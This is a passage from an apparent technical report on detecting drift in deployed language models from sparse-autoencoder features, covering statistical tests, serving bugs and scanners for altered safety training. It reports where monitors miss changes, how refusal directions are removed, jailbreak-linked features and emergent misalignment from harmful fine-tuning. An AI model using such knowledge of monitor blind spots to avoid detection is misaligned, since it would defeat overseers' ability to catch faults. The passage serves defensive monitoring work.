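|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 19 | 23 | 31 | 28 | 34 | 27 | 32 | 29 | 33 |
| *S* | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 18 | 20 | 27 | 31 | 39 |

The alarm goes off in window 9, although no single count comes near 48. After a rise of this size, *S* grows by an average of 5 per window, so detection takes seven or eight windows. Detecting a jump to 45 per window would take only two.

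A higher threshold *h* gives fewer false alarms but delays detection. For independent counts averaging 20, the average time to a false alarm is at least e^(0.43*h*) windows. With *h* = 37, this bound is about 8 million windows for one feature, or about 128 windows across 65,536 such features. One false alarm every 128 windows is close to the 1 per cent error rate of the single-window test. Raising *h* by a little over 5 makes false alarms about ten times as rare and adds only about one window to the delay, which is why CUSUM suits small, lasting changes.

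CUSUM's results depend on *k*. If the feature's average count rises only to 24, the total still tends to fall, so an alarm is unlikely. If the feature normally averages 28 at weekends, the total climbs every weekend even when nothing is wrong. The operator should therefore set the expected count separately for each hour and day of the week.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring deployed models as a problem of detecting changes quickly with few false alarms. No detector can beat a known lower bound on the detection delay, and *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) notes that CUSUM approaches this bound as false alarms become rarer. This holds only if the test uses the right probability distributions. In that paper's test on 33 measurements, which were wrongly treated as independent and normally distributed, CUSUM took 41 tokens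 to detect that a model had started making things up, far longer than the bound.

Recent work mostly applies CUSUM within a single answer or task. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) runs it on several channels of an agent's behaviour. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) keeps a similar running total, which resets, over windows of tokens. The same arithmetic would apply to feature counts across many customers over hours or days.

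### Comparing histograms

To compare how strongly a feature fires in more detail than the stored mean allows, the operator can divide its values into bins and compare the share of responses in each bin. If *p*ᵢ is the baseline share in bin *i* and *q*ᵢ is the share in the window, the population stability index (PSI) is

PSI = Σ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) ln(*q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

and the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is

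JSD = ½ Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ log₂(*q*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ), where *m*ᵢ = (*p*ᵢ + *q*ᵢ) / 2

The population stability index (PSI) and Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) are both zero when the live and baseline histograms match. JSD never exceeds 1, but PSI has no upper limit and becomes infinite if a bin is empty in only one of the histograms.

Suppose the refund feature still fires in 4 per cent of responses. In the baseline, half of its firings were weak and half were strong, but now three-quarters are weak. Over these two bins, PSI is 0.27 and JSD is 0.05. A common rule of thumb treats a PSI below 0.1 as stable and above 0.25 as a large change, so this counts as large. But if the operator adds a third bin for the 96 per cent of responses in which the feature doesn't fire, PSI falls to 0.011, which counts as stable. For SAE features, it is therefore better to test the firing rate separately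 and build the histogram only from responses in which the feature fires.

PSI and JSD measure the size of a change, not whether chance could explain it. If a feature's firing rate rises from 0.2 to 0.45 per cent, the PSI is 0.002 whether the window holds 10,000 responses or 100,000, but the exact p-value is about 10⁻⁶ for the smaller window and below 10⁻⁵⁰ for the larger. An operator who uses these distances needs to calculate them between windows of ordinary traffic and set each feature's threshold from the results.

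The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins and gives a p-value. It sorts the values from both periods and finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. But it requires storing the individual values, whereas ten bins per feature would add only about 2.6 megabytes per slice to the stored baseline. None of these methods can detect two features starting to fire in the same responses if each feature's own distribution stays the same.

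### Comparing whole vectors

Methods that compare whole activation vectors can detect changes in how the numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector *x* is from the baseline mean *μ*, allowing for the usual spread and correlation of the numbers:

*D*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

Here Σ is the baseline's covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how closely each pair rises and falls together. For two numbers with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, *D*² is 1.1 if both are 1 above their means, which fits their usual pattern, but 10 if one is 1 above and the other 1 below.

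*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) distinguishes tests that compare a window with a reference set from scores for individual observations. Mahalanobis distance can be used for either. To test for drift, the operator replaces *x* with the window's mean and multiplies *D*² by the number of responses. This version misses changes that leave the mean unchanged, such as when half the responses move up and half move down by the same amount. It also needs a lot of data, because the covariance matrix of an 8,192-number vector has about 34 million distinct entries.

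Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect changes in shape as well as in the mean. It gives each pair of vectors a similarity that shrinks from 1 towards 0 as the vectors move apart, usually exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / *σ*), where *σ* sets the scale. Then

MMD² = average similarity within the baseline + average similarity within the window − 2 × average similarity between them

If all three averages are 0.8, the result is 0. If the average similarity between the window and the baseline is only 0.5, while the averages within each set stay at 0.8, the result is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.6. To get a p-value, the operator pools the vectors from both sets, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, and counts how often the random groups differ by at least as much as the real ones.

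Comparing two samples of 100,000 vectors this way involves 20 billion pairs. In speed tests by Zakharov and colleagues, MMD ran out of memory on a large graphics processor at smaller sample sizes than their own nearest-neighbour test did. Rare changes also have little effect on MMD. If only a share *ε* of responses changes, MMD² is *ε*² times what it would be if they all changed, so a change in 0.25 per cent of responses produces 1/160,000 of the full value. Even a large MMD doesn't show which feature to investigate.

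### Comparing the order of features

A coarser method ranks the features in both periods and compares the rankings. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* describes a version for attributions, which measure how much each input contributed to a model's predictions. It uses the normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG):

NDCG = Σ *a*(feature at live rank *i*) / log₂(*i* + 1), divided by Σ *a*(feature at baseline rank *i*) / log₂(*i* + 1)

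where *a* is the feature's baseline attribution. In AWS's example, a college admissions model has baseline attributions of 0.70 for test score, 0.50 for school grades and 0.05 for class rank. In live data the order is reversed. The score is 0.715 / 1.040 = 0.69, and the service raises an alert because this is below 0.90.

An operator could use firing rates instead of attributions, but the score would stay at 1 if every feature fired twice as often. Changes among rare features would also have little effect, since their baseline rates are small. A ranking is therefore useful as a summary for people but a poor alarm for individual features.

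### Which tests worked in practice

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared tests on two sets of small images. They added noise, rotated images, removed examples of a class and made other changes, then counted how many of these shifts each test detected. To their surprise, separate KS tests with a Bonferroni correction did about as well as MMD. The best combination, KS tests on the class probabilities from an image classifier, detected 70 per cent of the shifts with 1,000 images and 79 per cent with 10,000. The best versions of MMD detected 61 per cent with 1,000 images, the largest sample the researchers tried with MMD because of the computation it required.

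Changes affecting few images were harder to detect. With 10,000 images, the best KS method detected 86 per cent of the shifts when every image had changed, but 66 per cent when a tenth had. The tests also flagged a difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, because the sixes were drawn slightly differently in each. The difference was real but, in the paper's check, did not harm the classifier.

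Newer results are less favourable to testing one measurement at a time. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) used artificial data streams in which the distribution of each input stayed fixed while its relationship to the correct answer changed. PSI, JSD and similar tests on single inputs missed the change in four of five families of streams, while MMD and tests on random combinations of inputs detected it in all five. MMD and the combination tests had some advantage because they also received the correct answer as an input.

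These findings are compatible because noise and rotation change individual measurements, which tests on each measurement can detect, while the artificial streams excluded such changes. For the support assistant, tests on single features are suited to detecting a rise in one rare feature, and co-firing counts are suited to detecting changes in which features fire together.

Pullu and colleagues also inserted changes into 137.5 million rows of data from the online retailer Trendyol, using a label they had constructed. A faster form of MMD, which replaces each row with a few hundred random features and compares their averages, did best. When the changes altered about 5 to 10 per cent of labels, it flagged 80.4 per cent of the affected windows and 3.2 per cent of the unaffected ones. It flagged none of the affected windows when the changes altered less than 0.6 per cent of labels. Each result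 comes from a single run, but the failure on weak changes is consistent with MMD diluting them.

On the same data, separate KS tests raised an alarm in every window, including those where nothing had changed. Two columns of identification numbers differed between the baseline and the windows because the team had sampled the baseline differently from the windows. An operator could make the same mistake by building a baseline from the first requests each morning and comparing it with traffic from the whole day.

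A test on all traffic can miss a change in a small but important part of it. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) monitored the comments sent to a toxicity classifier using a Jensen-Shannon measure of the overall text, and added separate monitors for attacks on identity groups, uncertain predictions and missed toxic comments. The narrower monitors detected risks that the overall measure missed. Each needed its own threshold, and the monitor for missed toxic comments relied on correct labels, which an operator may not have in time.

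### Embedding drift in production

*Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) reports on 18 months of using drift detection in a commercial monitoring product. The system works on embeddings, which are vectors that a neural network computes to represent a text's meaning. It sorts the baseline embeddings into clusters of similar texts and assigns each new text to the nearest cluster. It then uses the JSD to measure how differently the baseline and new texts are distributed across the clusters. In the paper's experiments, using more than about 6 to 10 clusters increased sensitivity only slightly.

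One customer, an online design platform, used the system on search queries. The system compared a baseline of 500,000 queries with 1.3 million more over two and a half months, in 24-hour windows. Drift rose in the fifth week and stayed high. Most of the rise came from one cluster of gibberish and non-English queries. The cause was a change that week in how the data pipeline handled such queries.

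This is good evidence that the method can find a real change and help engineers trace it. But most of the authors worked for Fiddler AI, which sells the product, and they don't report how many false alarms it raised or how many changes it missed. The system also measured changes only in the embeddings of the queries, so it could miss a fault inside a model that answered them. Users wanted more than a drift score, so the company added example texts and distinctive words for each cluster. SAE features with good descriptions could offer similar help.

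### Zero-Direction Probing

Most of these methods look for changes in activity that the baseline already contains. Pandey (2025), in *Zero-Direction Probing*, instead looks for activity where the baseline had none. If no baseline activation has any component along a certain direction, that direction is silent. The main score is the share of the new activations' squared length that lies along silent directions:

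leakage = ‖*Ĥ V*₀‖² / ‖*Ĥ*‖²

where the rows of *Ĥ* are the new activations and the columns of *V*₀ are the silent directions. Suppose the baseline activations are (1, 2, 0) and (3, 1, 0), so that the third direction is silent. If the first activation becomes (1, 2, 0.5), leakage is 0.25 / 15.25, or 1.6 per cent. If both activations double to (2, 4, 0) and (6, 2, 0), leakage is zero. The method therefore misses any change within directions already in use, such as an existing feature firing more often.

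Pandey proves that leakage on the same inputs implies a change in the activations, and gives a minimum size for the change along its strongest direction. Pandey also claims a minimum along the weakest direction, but this doesn't follow, because a change along one silent direction can leave all the others untouched. A further result assumes that the model's outputs don't respond to silent directions, so small changes confined to those directions have almost no effect on the outputs. Under that assumption, leakage would be evidence that the activations had changed, but not that the change was harmful.

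The theory also gives an alarm threshold that needs no past data but assumes that activations are independent Gaussian noise. With many tokens, this threshold is close to the share of silent directions. If a tenth of the directions were silent, leakage would have to exceed about 10 per cent to raise an alarm. An unchanged model given the same prompts would leak almost nothing, so this threshold could miss substantial changes.

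Other results put an upper bound on how much a small fine-tuning update can leak, and show that a running estimate of the silent directions improves with more data if those directions are clearly separated from the active ones. The paper reports no experiments, so it does not show whether real models have enough silent directions, or whether leakage from a faulty update would stand out from rounding noise.

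## What can make internal features drift?

Internal features drift for three reasons: users send different inputs, the model changes, or the system that serves the model changes. The right response depends on the cause. A rush of Christmas questions requires no fix, but an unplanned change to the weights may require a rollback, and a faulty server requires an engineer to repair it.

### Separating the three causes

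The support assistant's operator compares live traffic with its baseline, and compares current activations on the fixed test prompts with the stored ones. In the table, "moved" means a difference larger than the noise floor.

| Live traffic moved? | Fixed test prompts moved? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Users are sending different inputs |
| Yes | Yes | The model or the serving system has changed, and the inputs may have changed too |
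| No | Yes | The model or the serving system has changed in a way that barely affects current traffic |
| No | No | Nothing that these measurements can detect |

The operator needs a reference copy to tell whether the model or the serving system has changed. This is the accepted version of the model, running on trusted software and hardware away from customers. The operator first replays the test prompts on this copy to confirm that it still reproduces the baseline. If it doesn't, the SAE or the counting code may be at fault. The operator then loads the current production weights onto the same machine and replays the prompts again.

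Suppose the refund feature fired on 12 of 200 test prompts in the baseline and now fires on 19 in production. If the production weights also give 19 on the reference machine, the weights have changed. If they give 12, the weights are fine and the serving system is causing the difference. Comparing checksums of the weight files is faster, but as Messenger points out, a checksum only confirms an exact copy, so it also fails after legitimate quantization or conversion to another file format.

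The test prompts can also miss a fault that none of them triggers. If none of the 200 is in Norwegian, a fault that affects only Norwegian conversations shifts the features on live traffic but not on the test prompts, so it looks like a change in the customers. To check, the operator can replay a sample of recent live conversations on the reference copy. If production and the reference copy give the same features for the same text, the shift comes from a change in the text.

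### Do unfamiliar inputs activate more features or fewer?

Two papers from 2026 seem to give opposite answers. *At the Edge of Understanding* found that unfamiliar text activated more SAE features. At layer 6 of an eight-layer GPT-2 trained only on clean children's stories, a typing error in every word raised the number of active features by nearly 30 per cent. The same trend appeared at layer 19 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B on exam questions with typing errors. Errors in 5 per cent of the words cut Llama's accuracy from 66.7 to 51.0 per cent.

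Some of the rise in Llama may come from how it splits text into tokens. A misspelt word often becomes several tokens, and more features can fire when there are more tokens. The small GPT-2 doesn't have this problem because it reads one character at a time and the errors didn't change the length of any text.

A test on jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model past its safety training) also avoids it by reading only the last token of each prompt. Among 9,938 such prompts, those that succeeded against Llama activated more features overall than those that failed. Of the 100 features most correlated with success, an average of 10.2 fired on successful prompts and 5.3 on unsuccessful ones, though choosing the features by that correlation guarantees some gap between these two averages.

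Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, found that harder inputs make the last hidden state sparser. This state is the activation vector at the final layer and the last token of the prompt. Their main measure is

top-*k* energy = sum of squares of the largest *k* per cent of the numbers / sum of squares of all the numbers

A higher value means that fewer numbers account for most of the vector's squared length. In Qwen2.5-7B, this value rose with the difficulty of maths problems, across the five levels of one set and across 10,000 problems from another. In Qwen2.5-3B, it also rose when multiple-choice questions had more wrong options, or when a text given to the model contradicted what it had learned. The trend is clear in averages over a dataset but noisy for individual questions.

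The two measures can move in opposite directions on the same activations. The six-feature toy SAE shows this on two vectors of equal length.

| Activation | Share of squared length in the largest number | Features that fire |
|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0) | 64% | refund request |
| (2, 0, 0, 0) | 100% | delivery address, refund request, product comparison |

The vector (2, 0, 0, 0) is as sparse as possible by Jin and colleagues' measure, but it activates three features because it lies between several feature directions and matches none exactly.

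The papers also looked at different layers. When Jin and colleagues varied the length of the context, the difference appeared in the final layers and hardly at all in the intermediate ones, where the SAE results come from. The kinds of input differ as well, since a misspelt easy question and a cleanly written hard one are unfamiliar in different ways. So the findings don't contradict each other, but neither establishes that unfamiliar inputs generally make activations more sparse or less sparse. An operator using either measure has to test whether unfamiliar requests raise or lower it at the layer being monitored.

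### Scoring how unfamiliar a request is

*At the Edge of Understanding* combines the surprise of the active features with the SAE's reconstruction error in an energy score:

energy = reconstruction error / *s* + Σ *z*ᵢ ln((1 − *p*ᵢ) / *p*ᵢ)

Here *s* is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, *z*ᵢ is the value of feature *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the share of training examples on which it fires. Rarer features get larger weights, so a feature that fires on 4 per cent of examples has a weight of 3.2, while one that fires on 0.2 per cent has a weight of 6.2.

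In the small GPT-2, average energy rose from 527.9 on clean stories to 568.7 when half the words had errors. In Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 771.8 to 858.9 when 80 per cent of words had errors, but the scores of clean and altered texts overlapped more than in GPT-2, probably because Llama's training data contained many typing errors. The score is therefore better suited to tracking a daily average than to judging a single customer's message.

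Counting active features works only if the SAE lets the number vary. A top-*k* SAE always keeps the same number of features, so only their identity and strength can show that an input is unusual. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses this type of SAE on image classifiers. For each image, the method compares the active features at several layers with the average features of the predicted class, and flags the image if the mean cosine similarity is too low.

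With a transformer-based classifier, the method reached an average AUC of 0.924 on eight sets of unfamiliar images, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven existing methods. At a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images, it accepted an average of 26 per cent of unfamiliar ones, ranging from 3.5 per cent for handwritten digits to 84 per cent for a set chosen to resemble the familiar classes. With ResNet-50, an older type of network, its AUC was only 0.003 higher than that of the best existing method.

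The best layer for detecting a change depended on the kind of change. Blurred or otherwise corrupted images stood out more in earlier layers and largely blended in with normal images in the final layer. Some other image sets were easiest to detect at the final layer. We can't tell from these tests whether language models behave similarly, but if they do, a monitor at one late layer could miss a change in the surface form of customers' messages. A support assistant has no predicted class to compare features with, but the operator could compare them with the average features of each type of request instead.

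### Harmless changes in context and formatting

Feature activity can change a great deal even when the request stays the same. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) took 1,000 short prompts, such as "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert at the downtown theater", and altered each in six ways. They read the activations at the same word of the original text in every version, using 27 SAEs across eight models. They measured overlap as the number of features active both before and after the change, divided by the number active before or after it.

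| Change to the prompt | Example | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant sentence in front | "The office window was closed before lunch." | 0.38 |
| Distracting instruction in front | A note to ignore a remark about bicycles | 0.36 |
| Instruction about how to respond | "Restate and answer this same request:" | 0.39 |
| Format label | "Prompt:" | 0.38 |
| Extra punctuation | A comma after "tickets" | 0.69 |
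| One word replaced | "Olivia" for "Maya" | 0.78 |

At an overlap of 0.38, nearly half of the original features have stopped firing and a similar number of new ones have started. Much of this happens because attention carries information from the added text to the later word. In the small Pythia model, blocking attention to the added text removed more than 90 per cent of the effect for both kinds of added sentence.

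These changes are systematic, so they don't average out over many requests. Mei and Ma picked the features that moved most consistently under some versions of a change and tested them on new versions. Those features moved in the expected direction 95 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for randomly chosen features that had also moved.

Suppose the shop's website starts adding the product page's title to the start of every customer's message. The same features will rise or fall in thousands of conversations, and a statistical test will correctly detect a large change, even though the answers may be as good as before. Two linear safety probes in the same study were much more stable than the features they read. Their AUC stayed above 0.90 under all six changes, and only 4.2 to 9.5 per cent of their decisions changed.

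The effect on whole responses may be smaller than the table suggests, because Mei and Ma measured features at a single token, and a feature that stops firing there may still fire elsewhere in the response. Their prompts were also only 5 to 30 words long, so one extra sentence was a large addition.

The operator can make such alarms easy to explain by running two sets of test prompts. One set enters through the website like a customer's message and picks up whatever the website adds. The other goes straight to the model with a frozen copy of the old template. If the activations shift only for the prompts sent through the website, the cause is the template or something else that acts on the prompt before it reaches the model.

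### Fine-tuning reuses existing features

An existing SAE may still be able to describe a model that has changed. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six base models, which had learned only to continue text, and applied them to the chat models fine-tuned from them. They measured how much of the variation in the activations the SAEs failed to reconstruct. Switching from ordinary text to chat conversations raised this error by about 5 per cent, and switching from the base model to the chat model added only 2 to 3 per cent.

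Reconstruction error alone would be a weak alarm for fine-tuning, because it responded more to the change of text than to the change of model. Comparing which features fired was more informative. The researchers gave both versions of each model identical text and selected the tokens where the two versions' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, typically 13 to 17 per cent of tokens, depending on the layer. On those tokens, the overlap between the two versions' active features was between 0.1 and 0.5. The SAE still captured much of what had changed, since its error was only 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two versions' activations.

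Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire and creates few new ones. They tested this on refusal in Gemma-2-2B by finding features that respond more to harmful requests than to harmless ones. Only 5 of the 64 strongest such features in the chat model were also among the 64 strongest in the base model. The team then built a direction in activation space from the chat model's 64 features. Removing it from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100 to about 10 per cent. Removing a direction built from the base model's 64 features cut the share only to about 70 per cent.

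This is good evidence that the chat model uses those features to refuse. The small overlap of 5 in 64 is harder to interpret because the team had to format the prompts differently for the two models. Mei and Ma's results show that formatting alone can change which features fire. Earlier studies that the team reviews also found that existing features grew stronger after fine-tuning, including in emergent misalignment, where training on narrow harmful examples makes a model misbehave more widely.

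Old feature counts are therefore still worth comparing after fine-tuning, although Duan's results on stale probes are a reason not to trust every old label. A short list of safety features chosen on the old model could miss the features that matter in the new one, so the operator should compare all 65,536 features on the fixed test prompts. Live traffic wouldn't be enough, because the operator can't tell from a low overlap alone whether the model or the text has changed. The overlap of 0.1 to 0.5 after fine-tuning includes the 0.36 to 0.39 that Mei and Ma got by adding a sentence or label.

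### Detecting altered safety training

The activation scanner described earlier, which Messenger calls AMS, targets one kind of model change. AMS has a check that needs no baseline. It projects the activations of the harmful and harmless prompts onto the direction that separates them and calculates

separation = (mean of harmful prompts − mean of harmless prompts) / pooled standard deviation

A separation above 3.5 passes, a value from 2.0 to 3.5 gives a warning, and anything lower counts as critical. Messenger tested this on 14 models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. The results for harmful content were:

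| Type of model | Tested | Flagged (separation below 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, with ordinary safety training | 7 | 1 |
| Base model, without safety training | 2 | 2 |
| Refusal direction removed ("abliterated") | 2 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned to be "uncensored" | 3 | 2 |

The one flagged model in the first row, a version of Mistral 7B, was labelled ordinary but complied with 95 per cent of harmful test requests, so the warning was useful. The two misses were the altered Gemma model, which complied with every harmful request, and the uncensored Llama model already described.

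Messenger had chosen the thresholds using the same 14 models. A fairer test sets the thresholds using 13 models and classifies the one left out, repeating this for each model. This put 10 of the 14 (71 per cent) in the right category, but with so few models, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 92 per cent. For 26 of the 42 combinations of model and safety concept, the uncertainty from the choice of prompts also spanned the pass mark.

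A model can have a high separation and still comply with harmful requests. The ordinary Llama 3.1 8B had a separation of 5.67 and complied with 57 per cent of them, while its uncensored version had a separation of 5.45 and complied with 97 per cent. Across all 14 models, the correlation between separation and compliance was −0.55.

An operator with a baseline can also compare the model's directions with stored ones. The altered Llama model had a similarity of 0.55 to the original, and another uncensored model had 0.38, both far below the limit of 0.8. But the models that should have passed were unchanged or quantized copies, so the tests don't show how often harmless fine-tuning, such as teaching the assistant about new products, would set off an alarm.

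A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds on one data-centre processor, so an operator could run it before every release. Messenger recommends testing the model's behaviour as well. Messenger suggests that AMS may have missed the uncensored Llama model because the model's fine-tuning mainly changed the last layer or the step that turns activations into token probabilities. A monitor that reads a middle layer can't detect changes to later parts of the model.

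### Anthropic's three serving bugs

Serving faults can degrade a model's answers without changing its weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults that overlapped in August and September 2025 and affected several Claude models.

- **Wrong servers.** From 5 August, the system sent 0.8 per cent of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for very long inputs. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August made this worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30 per cent of the people using the coding tool Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.
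- **Corrupted output.** On 25 August, engineers deployed a faulty setting to servers using Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.
- **Faulty token selection.** A change to the code that picks each token exposed a hidden bug in the compiler for the same chips. A fast method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, and could drop the best token altogether. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September.

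Users began complaining in early August, but the complaints looked like normal variation, and Anthropic didn't investigate until late in the month. Its usual safeguards were benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and initial releases to a small group of users. The evaluations didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

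Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations, planning to run them continuously on production systems, and adding tests for unexpected characters. The post-mortem doesn't discuss internal activations, so we can only infer from where each fault arose whether a baseline would have helped.

The misrouting is the most promising case, but only if the long-input servers computed different activations for the same text, and Anthropic doesn't say whether they did. With 0.8 per cent of requests misrouted, sending 100 test prompts through the production router would have had a 55 per cent chance of reaching a wrong server at least once, and sending 500 would have had a 98 per cent chance. Each prompt would have needed a new session, because the router tended to send follow-up messages to the same server.

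To detect the fault from features in live traffic, the operator would have had to count them separately for each server type. Suppose the same fault hit the support assistant, and a feature that normally fires in 4 per cent of responses fired in 8 per cent of those from the wrong servers. The daily total would rise only from 4,000 to 4,032, well within normal random variation. But among the 800 misrouted responses, the count would be 64 instead of 32, enough to raise an alarm when 100 features are monitored. A simpler check, which needs no activations, is to count the short requests that arrive at servers meant for long ones.

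The corrupted output's effect on internal features depends on where the error entered the calculation, which Anthropic describes only as "during token generation". Once a Thai word is in the answer, the model processes it while producing the next token, so features for Thai text would probably fire. Feature counts on live answers might have shown this, but searching for unexpected characters is more direct and takes less compute.

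The token-selection bug arose after the last layer. The activations on a fixed prompt or a stored answer would therefore have been correct, because the model reads that text without choosing any tokens. To catch such a bug, the operator also needs some test prompts that the production system answers anew. The operator can then compare each chosen token with the probabilities that a reference copy of the model calculates for the same text.

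Even that might have worked only intermittently. The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it changed with unrelated factors such as whether debugging tools were on. Code that reads activations during generation could plausibly have changed it too, so a fault of this kind might disappear while the monitor is running.

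## Do internal signals change before outputs do?

Several research teams report that a model's activations change before its answers do. If so, a monitor that reads activations could warn the operator while the answers still look normal. But researchers use "before" in four senses, and the kind of warning the operator would get depends on which sense is meant.

| "Before" means | Invented example | What the operator gains |
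|---|---|---|
| At a smaller dose of bad training data | A feature rises with 5 per cent harmful examples, and the answers get worse only with 25 per cent | Grounds to reject a model whose answers still look fine |
| At an earlier training step | A reading crosses its limit at step 40, and the answers get worse at step 60 | Time to stop the training run |
| At an earlier token of a response | A probe's score rises at token 50, and the harmful sentence starts at token 200 | A chance to cut the answer short |
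| At an earlier date in service | Feature counts move on Tuesday, and customers complain on Friday | Time to go back to the previous version |

Evidence for one of these doesn't establish the others. A model trained on 5 per cent harmful data may never give a harmful answer, however long it stays in service. Detecting a signal at that dose shows that the measurement is sensitive, but not whether or when the answers will get worse. The warnings also differ greatly in how much time they give. The support assistant produces a token every 25 milliseconds, so a lead of 150 tokens lasts less than four seconds, which is long enough for a program to stop the answer but not for a person to read it.

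### At a smaller dose

The evidence for an early signal is strongest for dose, meaning the amount of bad training data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on bad advice or insecure code until it misbehaved on unrelated questions. They then used an SAE with 2.1 million features to find what had changed inside the model. One feature had become much more active. It normally fires on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original model's activations caused misbehaviour, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations reduced misbehaviour, which is good evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour.

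The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and varied the share that were incorrect. At 5 per cent incorrect, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active for both health advice and code, but the model gave no misaligned answers to the 44 test prompts. Misaligned answers appeared at 25 per cent incorrect for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

The test's strictness helps to explain the gap. It counted answers as misaligned only if they showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical, so a wish for more power didn't count. The test could have missed milder changes at 5 per cent.

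The team also found the feature with hindsight, when it already had misaligned models to study. An operator who didn't know what to look for would face 2.1 million features. Wang and colleagues partly tested whether such an operator could find the right one by ranking features by how much their activation rose on the fine-tuning data, without using the misalignment test. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were among the top 100, a short enough list for a person to read. But the operator would still have to recognise which of the 100 mattered, and the team describes its case as relatively easy.

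In *CANARY*, Parekh (2026) claims to detect far smaller shares of harmful training data. The method runs the same prompts through the original and the fine-tuned model and subtracts one activation from the other at the last token of each prompt. It passes the difference through an SAE, discards features that mostly reflect writing style, and uses the squared length of the remainder as its score. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open-weight model, this score separated models whose training data contained 1 per cent harmful medical advice from clean ones with an AUC of 1.000. Parekh claims that no output test detects anything until the harmful share reaches 7.5 per cent.

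The evidence for that claim about outputs is weak. Across these doses, Parekh tried only one output test, which generates text after exaggerating the differences between the two models' token probabilities. It used 30 prompts and counted a detection only if more than 5 per cent of the answers, meaning at least two, were harmful. A model that gave harmful answers 5 per cent of the time would go undetected more often than not. The exaggeration can also make the text incoherent, and did so at the setting where the test found the most harm. Elsewhere, Parekh reports a harm rate of 70 per cent for a copy of the same model trained on 5 per cent harmful data. That is hard to reconcile with outputs showing no sign of harm below 7.5 per cent, unless the prompts or the scoring differed.

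It is also unclear whether the internal score measures harmful content. The gap between contaminated and clean models rose only from 3.28 standard deviations at 1 per cent harmful data to 3.67 at 20 per cent, and a score that measured harmful content should have risen more. In the method's favour, harmless fine-tuning didn't raise the score. But detection was weaker in SmolLM2-1.7B, with an AUC of about 0.82 at 5 per cent harmful data, and in a version of the Qwen model fine-tuned with a very small LoRA, where the AUC was between 0.82 and 0.86.

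A more careful experiment gives a less favourable result for small doses of harmful training data. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step before it answers, on sets of 6,000 medical answers and varied the share that was subtly harmful. The main output test used 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether the model would turn down resources or powers its task didn't need. A second language model classified the replies.

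Kaplan used the published code of *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* to measure how far the activations had moved along directions for traits such as power-seeking. The table shows this shift as a percentage of the shift at 100 per cent harmful data, and shows changes in answers in percentage points. Both are measured relative to a model fine-tuned only on correct advice.

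| Harmful share of training data | 7.5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal power-seeking reading | −1% | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |
| Change in well-behaved answers, reasoning on | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Change in well-behaved answers, reasoning off | – | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Harmful answers to new medical questions, reasoning off | – | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

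With reasoning on, the internal signal seems to change well before the answers do. It is halfway to its full shift at 50 per cent harmful data, while the answers stay normal until 90 per cent. With reasoning off, most of that lead disappears, because the same weights give clearly worse answers at 50 per cent.

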